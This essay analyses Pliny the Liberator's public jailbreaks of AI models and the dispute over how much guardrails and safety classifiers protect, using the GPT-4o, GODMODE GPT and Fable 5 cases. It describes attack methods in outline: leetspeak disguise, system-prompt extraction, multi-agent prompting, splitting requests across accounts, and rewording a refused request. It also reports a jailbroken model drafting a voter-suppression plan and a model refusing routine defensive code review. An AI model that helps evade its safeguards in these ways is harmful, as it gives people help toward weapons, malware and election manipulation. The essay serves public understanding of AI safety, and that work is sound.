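# Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks and what they show about AI safety

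## Who is Pliny the Liberator, and what does he say his jailbreaks are for?

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a person who gets AI models to break their makers' rules and then publishes the prompts he used. He posts mostly on X, often within hours of a new model's release. Some people who work on AI safety take his record as proof that companies cannot prevent serious misuse of their systems. Others see his jailbreaks as harmless stunts, or think it reckless to publish the methods.

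One of the best-documented early cases is Pliny's jailbreak of GPT-4o, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 that afternoon, Pliny posted a short text that, VentureBeat (2024) reported, anyone could paste into ChatGPT to get round its restrictions. The text mixed arbitrary-looking symbols with exact instructions about the form of the reply. ChatGPT would then write explicit song lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray. OpenAI later patched the trick.

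Such a text is a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The word comes from the iPhone, whose owners used to remove Apple's restrictions to install their own software. Jailbreaking a chatbot takes less, because the attacker only types and can get a different answer from the same model without touching its code.

### Two layers of protection

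A chatbot can have two kinds of protection, and much of the disagreement about Pliny comes down to which of them he got past.

One is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. After a model has learned to produce text, its maker trains it further on examples of such requests, rewarding answers that decline and penalising answers that comply, until the model usually declines. The same network produces both refusals and ordinary answers, so any text that changes how the model handles a request may also change whether it declines. No maker can train on every possible phrasing, so an attacker looks for input unlike anything in the training examples. The show notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast episode with Pliny and his collaborator John V, describe his method roughly as adding "steered chaos" to pull the model away from the kind of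 text it was trained to handle.

The other is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its classifier scores an answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes it, and can cut the answer off partway.

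A jailbreak that gets past refusal training may still fail to get past the classifier. For example, a jailbreak might cast the model as a character in a story and get it to write out a synthesis route for a poison. The classifier can still detect the list of reagents and temperatures and block the answer. To get past both defenses, the attacker must also disguise the request or the answer, while keeping the answer accurate and readable. Two of Pliny's 2024 jailbreaks used a disguise called "leetspeak", which replaces letters with numerals. But getting past refusal training is only weak evidence that an attacker can also fool a second system built solely to detect dangerous text.

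Classifiers also cover a much narrower range of harms than refusal training does. Anthropic's research focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Where no classifier applies, refusal training may be the only barrier, so a screenshot of a chatbot writing explicit lyrics doesn't show how well a classifier blocks requests for help with nerve agents.

When VentureBeat asked Pliny which systems gave him the most trouble, he named those that accept only voice and those with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. He found GPT-4o among the easiest to jailbreak.

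Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, such as a phrasing that gets a model to read X-rays but fails on every other forbidden request. A universal jailbreak uses one technique to unblock a whole class of harmful requests. Someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions, and with only narrow jailbreaks would need a new trick for each. In a two-month test of its classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden queries and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. Latent Space instead uses "universal" for a "skeleton key" that works across many models and across text, images and other media. A prompt could be universal in that sense without getting a useful answer about weapons.

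Uplift is how much a model's help raises a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they already have. A model gives almost no uplift by reciting a drug recipe from an old textbook, but it might give a lot by finding the mistake in a novice's failed synthesis. Screenshots of jailbreaks can't show how much uplift a model gave, because that depends on whether the answer is correct and on what the reader could have found without it.

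### What he has done in public

Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier and had never done it before. That puts his start in the second half of 2023, which is hard to reconcile with VentureBeat's report that he launched his online community in May 2023. He took his name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who sailed towards the erupting Vesuvius and died there.

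The community, BASI PROMPT1NG, is a server on the chat platform Discord. It began with Pliny and a handful of people from Twitter setting each other puzzles. A typical puzzle was to get a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user had set up with private instructions, to reveal those instructions. According to Latent Space, John V co-founded the server, which had 40,000 members by December 2025.

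Getting models to reveal their system prompts, and publishing them, became a regular part of Pliny's work. A system prompt is the text an AI company places before each conversation to tell the model how to behave, and many companies keep theirs private. Unlike a recipe for a weapon, a leaked system prompt shows users what a company has asked of the model, so this is the part of his work where openness is easiest to defend.

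On 29 May 2024, sixteen days after the GPT-4o release, Pliny published "GODMODE GPT", a custom GPT with the jailbreak built in, so users didn't have to paste in a prompt. OpenAI removed it within hours, as Tom's Hardware reported in *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*. Besides using refusals and classifiers, a company that runs its own model can delete a tool or change the model overnight.

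He publishes many of his jailbreak prompts in an open collection called L1B3RT4S, a leetspeak spelling of "libertas", Latin for freedom. One line of characters appears so often in his prompts that people call it the "Pliny divider". Latent Space reports that models now produce it without being asked, even in WhatsApp messages, presumably because their training data includes pages with his prompts.

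Pliny announces new jailbreaks on X with a "jailbreak alert". Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) describes a typical one, from 6 August 2025, about GPT-OSS. OpenAI had just released GPT-OSS as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the company cannot keep safeguards in place. Pliny declared OpenAI beaten and the model liberated, and listed what he had got out of it: "Meth, Molotov, VX, malware." VX is a nerve agent. Before the release, OpenAI had tested the models against jailbreaks and found them about as resistant as its o4-mini model. It had also opened a $500,000 challenge in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others exploit them.

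The alert is weak evidence of danger. It ranges from a petrol bomb, which nobody needs a chatbot to make, to a chemical weapon that requires a skilled chemist and proper equipment, and its four words don't show how good any of the answers were. A jailbreak also adds little when a model's weights are open, since anyone with modest technical skill can train the refusals away.

This work has brought him recognition well outside hacker circles. TIME (2025) included him in the "Thinkers" category of its annual list of the most influential people in AI, describing him as a "Digital jailbreaker". It reported that he had over 100,000 followers on X.

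He also leads BT6, a smaller group that sells red-teaming. The Latent Space podcast counts 28 members, while the group's own site, *Frontier AI Red Team*, lists 27 and says they have reported more than 4,000 vulnerabilities. The group also says there that it has worked with several leading AI labs and with companies whose products serve over a billion users, but it names no client. Pliny was equally vague in 2024, when he told VentureBeat that he did contract work "including some red teaming" and that AI companies had been in touch and were impressed. He has plausibly done paid red-teaming, but these accounts don't show for whom or what he found. The podcast's hosts describe BT6 as uninterested, on principle, in any job whose data it cannot publish, which is in some tension with the site's promise of "total discretion" to prospective clients.

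### His case, and what he has demonstrated

Pliny's fullest statement in his own words is his interview with VentureBeat, which conducted it by direct message and printed it verbatim. In December 2025 he gave long podcast interviews to Latent Space and to *Intelligent Machines*, a show on the network TWiT (2025). The written accounts of both are summaries, and TWiT labels its own, *The Truth About AI Guardrails*, as AI-generated and human-reviewed. The sharper phrases in these summaries may therefore not be his, though the positions match what he wrote in 2024.

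Pliny is motivated partly by temperament. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he told VentureBeat, and he described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over the resources of a large company. He also believes that information should be free, and he applies this principle to both users and models without separating the two. He thinks users are better off knowing what models can do and what instructions they carry. He also speaks of "liberating the AI", and thinks that taking off its "chains" now would lower the chance of a later conflict between humans and sentient machines. The argument about users is a familiar position about censorship and doesn't depend on the argument about models. It is hardest to defend for information that would let a few people kill many. The argument about models requires them to have, or to be developing, interests that a restriction could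 injure. No jailbreak can show that they do, because a model that talks like a freed prisoner after a prompt about liberation is following the prompt.

He also argues that restrictions get in the way of honest people, including researchers who study dangerous behaviour. He says jailbreaks unlock humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis, and TWiT's summary adds that piling on safety layers makes models weaker. The X-ray in the GPT-4o case is a fair example. Someone with an X-ray but no doctor loses something when the model declines to read it, though nobody established that the diagnosis was any good. The complaint is reasonable when limits are in the wrong place, but it is a much weaker objection to a classifier that covers only weapons, because that classifier wouldn't block songs or X-rays.

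According to Latent Space, safety work should happen in "meatspace", meaning the physical world. The argument is that a recipe hurts nobody until someone gets materials and uses them, so society should guard the materials and watch for their use. This is persuasive for nerve agents, because precursor chemicals are hard to buy and governments already control them. It is far less persuasive for malware, which needs no materials and was on Pliny's own list in August 2025. The two approaches are also compatible, since a country can control precursors and still want chatbots to decline questions about them.

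His boldest claim is that guardrails only give the appearance of security. In 2024 he called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors", and the phrase in the Latent Space notes is "security theater". He argues that every guardrail breaks, and that even if one held, determined users could get the same help from open-weight models, which are close behind closed models and have no enforceable guardrails, so he concludes that guardrails burden honest users without stopping anyone.

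Pliny's record is good reason to believe that refusal training alone will not stop a skilled and persistent attacker. GPT-4o's refusal training held against him for about four hours, and TIME describes "mere hours" as typical for him. He says no company has yet built a model he could not crack. Whether he has also beaten classifiers on the most dangerous subjects is a separate question. He did not take part in Anthropic's $30,000 challenge in 2025. The question came up again in June 2026, when the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the guardrails on Fable 5 had failed too.

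Pliny argues for the second step but does not demonstrate it. Jailbreaking a model can't show how far open models trail or whether a delay is worth having, because both questions concern the whole industry. A barrier that an expert gets through can also be worth keeping if most people with bad intentions are not experts. Pliny would presumably reply that non-experts can use what experts publish, which is true, though in this case he is the expert publishing it.

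He defends publishing his jailbreaks as a public service. "Offense is the best defense," he told VentureBeat. He said red-teaming, "when done responsibly", is the best chance of finding and patching harmful flaws before they get out of hand. He had received warnings from AI companies but no bans, and he took this as a sign that most of them agreed. When asked about fake images of Taylor Swift, he asked in return whether the person who wrote the prompt, the company or the model is responsible for such a picture.

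Pliny's defence that his jailbreaks are a public service is hard to reconcile with his argument that guardrails are theatre. If guardrails are futile, there is little point in finding holes for companies to fix. In the same interview, he also said that, to his knowledge, none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. When someone reported that a prompt had stopped working, he said, a few retries or a couple of changed words would get it working again. If he is right, publishing the prompts helps mostly by raising public awareness, and they keep working for anyone who uses them. He has since changed his practice slightly, choosing in July 2026 to withhold a method.

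## Did he defeat the protections that matter most?

Some observers think Pliny's record shows that nobody knows how to stop a determined user from misusing an AI model. On 21 January 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote on X that no AI company on Earth could stop Pliny for 24 hours. He faulted the companies, which kept losing to one person despite having money, staff and full control of their models. A week later he added that DeepSeek's R1 had so much about Pliny in its training data that, if asked, it would write its own Pliny-style prompt and jailbreak itself.

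Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, accepts the premise and concludes that AI safety research has failed as a field. If he is right, that would be a reason to stop deferring to people who, like Yudkowsky, want governments to halt the development of more capable AI.

The premise supports Yudkowsky better than it supports Verdon. Yudkowsky was writing shortly before Anthropic published its research on classifiers, and Pliny's best-known wins until then were over refusal training, so "unsolved" was a fair description. To support Verdon's phrase, "failed as a field", we would also need evidence that the other methods don't work, and beating refusal training doesn't show that.

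The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) offers a third reading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that for today's systems "in practice, safeguards do solve most of the problems". He is critical of the companies, and in the same piece he calls the best standard that Anthropic offers "woefully inadequate", but he doesn't think a safeguard has to be unbreakable to be useful. On that view, Pliny's jailbreaks should be judged by which safeguards he broke and what he got by breaking them.

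### The dispute over Fable 5

The best test so far came in June 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier fires, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected organisations. In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. With these classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Anyone who could get Fable 5 to use its full hacking skill would have defeated a protection that matters.

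About a day after the launch, Pliny announced he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used multi-agent prompting, in which several AI agents work on the attack together, and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt.

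Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but this did not defeat the classifiers because they run separately. The company also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

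Anthropic is using "jailbreak" in a narrow sense here. The word usually includes talking a model out of a refusal, and Anthropic concedes in its reply that Pliny did that. So refusal training failed again, within about a day, on a model that Anthropic had worked unusually hard to protect.

The claim about the other model is plausible, though SecurityWeek doesn't say which model it was. Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable 5 would pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so Pliny's chemistry answers may well have come from Opus 4.8. If so, the classifier worked, and he jailbroke a weaker model. Alternatively, one of the agents in his set-up may have run on a different model.

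The usage review is weaker evidence. A company searching its own records finds only the misuse its tools can detect, and they might miss a really good jailbreak. Anthropic was also defending a product it had just put on sale. Pliny has an interest too, since his reputation depends on beating every new model.

Outside opinion doesn't settle the matter. Schneier took the bypass as real but did not say he had tested it. Matthias Urlichs, who commented on Schneier's post, accepted that Pliny had succeeded but doubted that it meant much, because Pliny seemed to have needed all his tools and experience that hardly anyone else has.

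The most useful outside test came from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells security scanning. Andre Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 0DIN ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 and that 11 worked on the first day. The same catalogue had produced 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall calls 11 a minimum because export controls took the model offline three days after launch and cut the testing short. 0DIN makes money from models' vulnerabilities, which makes its finding that Anthropic's models are getting much harder to jailbreak somewhat more credible. But Hall doesn't say what the 11 jailbreaks unblocked, and they could all have got past refusals on subjects that no classifier covers.

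### How well classifiers hold up

Anthropic's 2025 test of its first "Constitutional Classifiers" is the most fully described experiment. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of rules for what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content, then trained the classifiers on them.

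In the two-month test with ten forbidden questions, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of these classifiers, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. Willison was disappointed with that goal, and thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. He has a point, since an attacker with enough narrow jailbreaks doesn't need a universal one.

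Anthropic then ran a public challenge until 10 February 2025. Four people got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This showed that universal jailbreaks existed, although the earlier three thousand hours without a success had been good evidence that they were hard to find.

Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The share of requests wrongly refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the system took 23.7% more computing.

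Whether 4.4% is low depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each try had an independent 4.4% chance of working, someone who made 50 would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that catches one version of a trick will often catch the next. A company can also ban an account that is repeatedly flagged. The figure is therefore a better guide to how a casual attacker would do than to how Pliny would, since he is willing to keep trying.

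For Fable 5, Anthropic reported several tests of its cybersecurity classifiers:

- Bug hunters outside the company spent over 1,000 hours on them and found no universal jailbreak.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.
- An automated attacker tried short hacking tasks over 400 turns, going back and starting again whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, though not perfectly.

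The result with 30 public techniques suggests that copying an old prompt from a collection like Pliny's would not have been enough. It is much weaker evidence about a new attack that uses many agents and many turns.

Two government bodies also tested the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. That is the most worrying result of the launch tests, because the specialists had so little time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Both findings are reported in Anthropic's words. They are compatible, since a few experts can still break the strongest safeguard yet.

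Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak but that someone probably would. In July, someone claimed to have found one. The company aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch attackers while they are still at work. So Anthropic and Pliny agree that any guardrail can break, but disagree about whether one that slows attackers down is worth having.

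Known flaws may also go unfixed. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a 5 December report on a Greek technology site, a researcher described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots in July. He says that a jailbreak still works and that the company has not answered his emails. If he is right, Anthropic fixes some flaws more slowly than its public statements suggest, though this alone doesn't show how dangerous the flaw is.

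### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Decomposition, which means splitting a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, is a more basic problem for classifiers than any single trick. Suppose someone planning a bank robbery asks when the bank opens, when the guards change shift, how a time lock works and where to hire a van. Honest people ask each of these questions too. A clerk who hears only one of them has no reason to refuse, and a filter that judges requests one at a time has the same problem. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because "harmless" is the correct label for each question.

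In Pliny's multi-agent method, several agents may have each asked for one piece while another put the pieces together, although SecurityWeek's account doesn't include that detail.

A company can make decomposition harder by also blocking some of the harmless parts. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and has its classifier block requests that are probably innocent but close to dangerous ones. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than earlier models, and Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

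The other response is to look at many requests together. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. This works against someone who asks everything from one account. But an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models, so that no single account or company has the full set.

But decomposition has limits. An attacker has to know how to split the task and combine the answers, and someone who knows that needs less help to begin with. A novice could ask for the plan, but that request looks harmful and a filter can catch it, though an open-weight model might supply the plan if it is good enough. Some tasks also have one hard step that nobody can break into innocent pieces. Anthropic lets Fable 5 find software flaws that other widely available models can also find, because defenders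 need to find them too, but it tries to block the model from writing code that exploits them. If most of the difficulty lies in that step, guarding it prevents much of the danger.

So a filter that judges each request separately can't stop every harmful task that is split into harmless requests. It can still stop an attacker who needs help with a step that looks dangerous by itself.

In November 2026 Anthropic itself suggested that its filters were not good enough for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He argued that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Lisa Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of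 advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

A pause costs Anthropic sales, so it is more convincing than the company's praise for its own safeguards. But "improve" could mean either that the filters let too much through or that they are safe only at settings that block too many honest users. Decomposition, which splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, makes the second problem likely even if the filters are hard to fool.

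### How serious was the Fable 5 jailbreak?

After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to score jailbreaks. Anthropic's first proposal had four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique works on.
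- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A later draft from Anthropic turned these criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score each criterion and add up the scores to get a level. They can then raise the level, for instance if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however broad, easy or famous it is.

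The scale covers only cybersecurity, so Pliny's outputs on chemistry, explosives and manipulation fall outside it. The leaked system prompt doesn't count either, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. The table shows how the rest of his claim measures up against the four criteria.

| Criterion | If Pliny is right | If Anthropic is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Above zero, if Fable 5 gave hacking help that other tools could not | Zero: the answers were public or came from another model |
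| Breadth | Possibly high, if the method works on many hacking tasks | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Probably low: several agents and a skilled operator | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Depends on how much of the method he published | Not scored |

Ease of weaponization and discoverability depend on what Pliny released, not on whose account one accepts. SecurityWeek mentions screenshots and a system prompt, which would not let a beginner repeat the attack. If he packaged the method as a tool, as he did with GODMODE GPT in 2024, both scores would rise. Capability gain does depend on whose account one accepts, and the other scores matter only if there is some gain. Even in Pliny's account the gain is unclear, because "useful information" on cybersecurity could mean a textbook summary or a working attack.

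Anthropic's rule for scoring a jailbreak zero is sensible because it is based on uplift, though readers can fairly be suspicious when a company gives its own embarrassment a zero. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

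The rule has a weakness when the existing tools are other AI models. If several companies' models all provide the same dangerous help, each company can point to the others and score a jailbreak of its own model at zero. Attackers would be better off than they were a year earlier, but no single jailbreak's score would reflect that.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", the top level of the scale. That doesn't rule out a jailbreak at level 3. The company also widened the safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but Fable 5.1 still wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Fable 5.2, which came out in November, keeps the same arrangement. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it differs from Mythos 5.2 only in having stricter safeguards, mainly on biology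 and cybersecurity.

On the public evidence, Pliny bypassed Fable 5's refusal training but probably did not bypass its classifiers on the subjects they were built to guard. The conclusion about the classifiers is uncertain because it relies mostly on Anthropic's own claims. An outsider with the full transcripts could check it by confirming which model wrote each answer, putting the same questions to Opus 4.8 and a search engine, and asking a security expert whether Fable 5 had added anything.

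## Do his jailbreaks help anyone do serious harm, and is it reckless to publish them?

Nobody has publicly traced a case of serious harm to one of Pliny's prompts. That is some evidence that they haven't caused any, since he has been publishing them to a large audience for about three years. But such a case would be hard to spot. Someone who used one of his prompts to write malware would have no reason to mention it, and usually only the company running the model would have the transcript. So the argument is mostly about how much a jailbroken answer would help someone who wants to do harm, and whether publishing the prompts lets more such people use them.

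### How good are jailbroken answers?

Anthropic said in June that Pliny's Fable 5 outputs contained only public information. Even if a jailbroken model goes beyond that, its answers may be wrong. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues tested this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Bomb instructions are hard to grade without building the bomb, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then used eight existing jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked how many answers were right.

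The "tax" is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model usually solves 80 problems out of 100 but solves only 40 when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The highest tax in the study was 92%.

This is good evidence that a jailbreak can "work" and still produce rubbish. But some of the jailbreaks made answers only slightly worse, and an attacker can choose one of those. The study used Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old models, and did not test Pliny's prompts. His prompts often demand strange symbols and formatting, which may well make answers worse, but that is a guess.

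The tax is more reassuring about chemical weapons than about malware, because errors matter more in chemistry than in code. Someone can run faulty code, read the error message and ask the model to try again, but a faulty chemical synthesis may waste a week's work or injure them, and they may never learn which step was wrong.

Uplift trials instead measure whether people do better with a model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes one run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

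Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to show that AI made no difference. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubling them. It is still evidence against the idea that a chatbot from mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists.

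Trials using written tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people using only the internet.

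Models help more on paper than in the laboratory, most likely because they can supply knowledge but not practical skill. This fits Pliny's view that society should guard the physical steps. But it is no reason to worry less about hacking, which involves hardly any laboratory work.

All three trials tested models that came out well before Fable 5. A stronger model might identify a novice's mistake from a photograph, or suggest a simpler method with fewer ways to fail, so a null result from 2025 may not apply to newer models. Anthropic already expects Mythos 5 without safeguards to provide real uplift for hacking.

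Almost 90% of participants in the paper trial said they had little difficulty getting the sensitive biological information they needed, despite the models' safeguards. This result is awkward for both sides of the debate about Pliny. If novices rarely ran into a refusal, they had little use for his jailbreaks, but the safeguards were also doing little to stop them. Anthropic has since become much stricter about biology.

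Jailbroken models can also produce work that nobody could look up. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the news site Transformer jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 through a long conversation. The article doesn't link the jailbreak to Pliny. The model wrote an 11-page plan to discourage Americans from voting. The plan proposed 135 fake TikTok personas and 3,000 more accounts to flood comment sections, and it named Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas as targets.

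The document is disturbing, and "it's all on the internet" doesn't describe it well. But the plan called for a multimillion-dollar operation, and anyone with that budget could hire people who know how to run one. Transformer showed that Claude would write the plan, but it didn't show that the plan would work or that it was better than what a hired consultant would produce.

### The export controls on Fable 5

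The most detailed public comparison between a jailbroken model and competing models came out of a dispute that Pliny did not start. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

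Pliny had announced his own Fable 5 jailbreak only a couple of days before, but according to Anthropic, the government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also mentions researchers at several other companies. It says the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

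Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

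Moussouris objects that this is ordinary defensive work. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argues that removing the ability from a model would make it worse at all three. More than a hundred security experts signed an open letter against the controls, Techzine reported. Willison (2026) also thought the ban absurd, because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about the administration's motives.

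Moussouris is right about the use, but calling it "not a jailbreak" goes too far. Fable 5 declined a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it, which is a jailbreak in the usual sense. According to Anthropic, the model also wrote code in one case that showed how to exploit a flaw, which its classifiers are meant to prevent. Some overlap between defensive and offensive work is hard to avoid, because one way to test a fix is to attempt the attack and see whether it fails.

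The better argument against the controls is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, a much smaller Claude model. Anthropic badly wanted its product back on sale when it reported this, but outsiders with the report could repeat the tests, and Moussouris also expected other leading models to find the same bugs.

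The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that this was the harm she had predicted. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so those that most need help are stuck with Opus 4.8 whenever the classifier fires. She wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to get in defenders' way or to use a lot of computing power.

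Her complaint is persuasive because the new classifier blocks work that weaker models will also do. Attackers can switch to those models, while a company that has built its workflow around Fable 5 puts up with the false alarms. Her complaint would be less persuasive if the classifier blocked something only Fable 5 could do.

### Do open-weight models make the filters pointless?

Pliny argues that open-weight models make filters on closed ones pointless. By July 2026 he had a stronger example in Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. Moussouris made a related argument about export controls. She expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos within months, and the United States cannot recall a model that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

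An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job. If Kimi K3 can do it, a filter on Fable 5 mostly leads the attacker to use another model. In the Amazon case, for example, even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration.

But the argument applies only to tasks that open models can already do. "Near-frontier" open models still trail the best closed ones, and the hardest hacking tasks are likely to be among those they can't do yet. If a closed model can find a kind of flaw that no open model will find for another six months, a filter that holds for that long gives defenders time to find and fix those flaws first. That delay is very useful in cybersecurity because a fix installed in time makes the attack useless. It is less useful if the filter also blocks defenders, which is why Moussouris wants them to have broad access.

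So the open-weight argument is a good reason to keep filters narrow and to adjust them as open models improve. Anthropic already aims to do roughly this for hacking, though its safety margin also blocks many things that other widely available models can do. The argument doesn't show that a filter on the most advanced abilities is useless, unless open models have those abilities too.

Biology is harder to judge. A six-month delay doesn't protect people permanently if they can't be protected the way software can be updated. But it does give governments and companies some time to tighten controls on materials and see whether newer models help beginners in the laboratory.

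### Is it reckless to publish the prompts?

The argument against publishing jailbreaks is that people can then use them without the skill needed to find them. Pliny may need years of practice to find a prompt that someone else can paste in a few seconds, and users of GODMODE GPT didn't even have to paste one.

CNAS and Anthropic have each proposed a way to score jailbreaks, and both support this argument, though neither accuses Pliny of anything. CNAS would ask how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, and it distinguishes between openly publishing a technique and a prompt. A technique still leaves the reader with work to do. Anthropic's scale gives a public technique the full score for discoverability and gives zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

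Publishing a jailbreak is more dangerous when it is slow to be fixed. Futurism reported on a 2025 Ben-Gurion University study that found a jailbreak discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading chatbots. Pliny had said much the same about his own prompts in 2024. Both the study and his remark predate Fable 5's classifiers.

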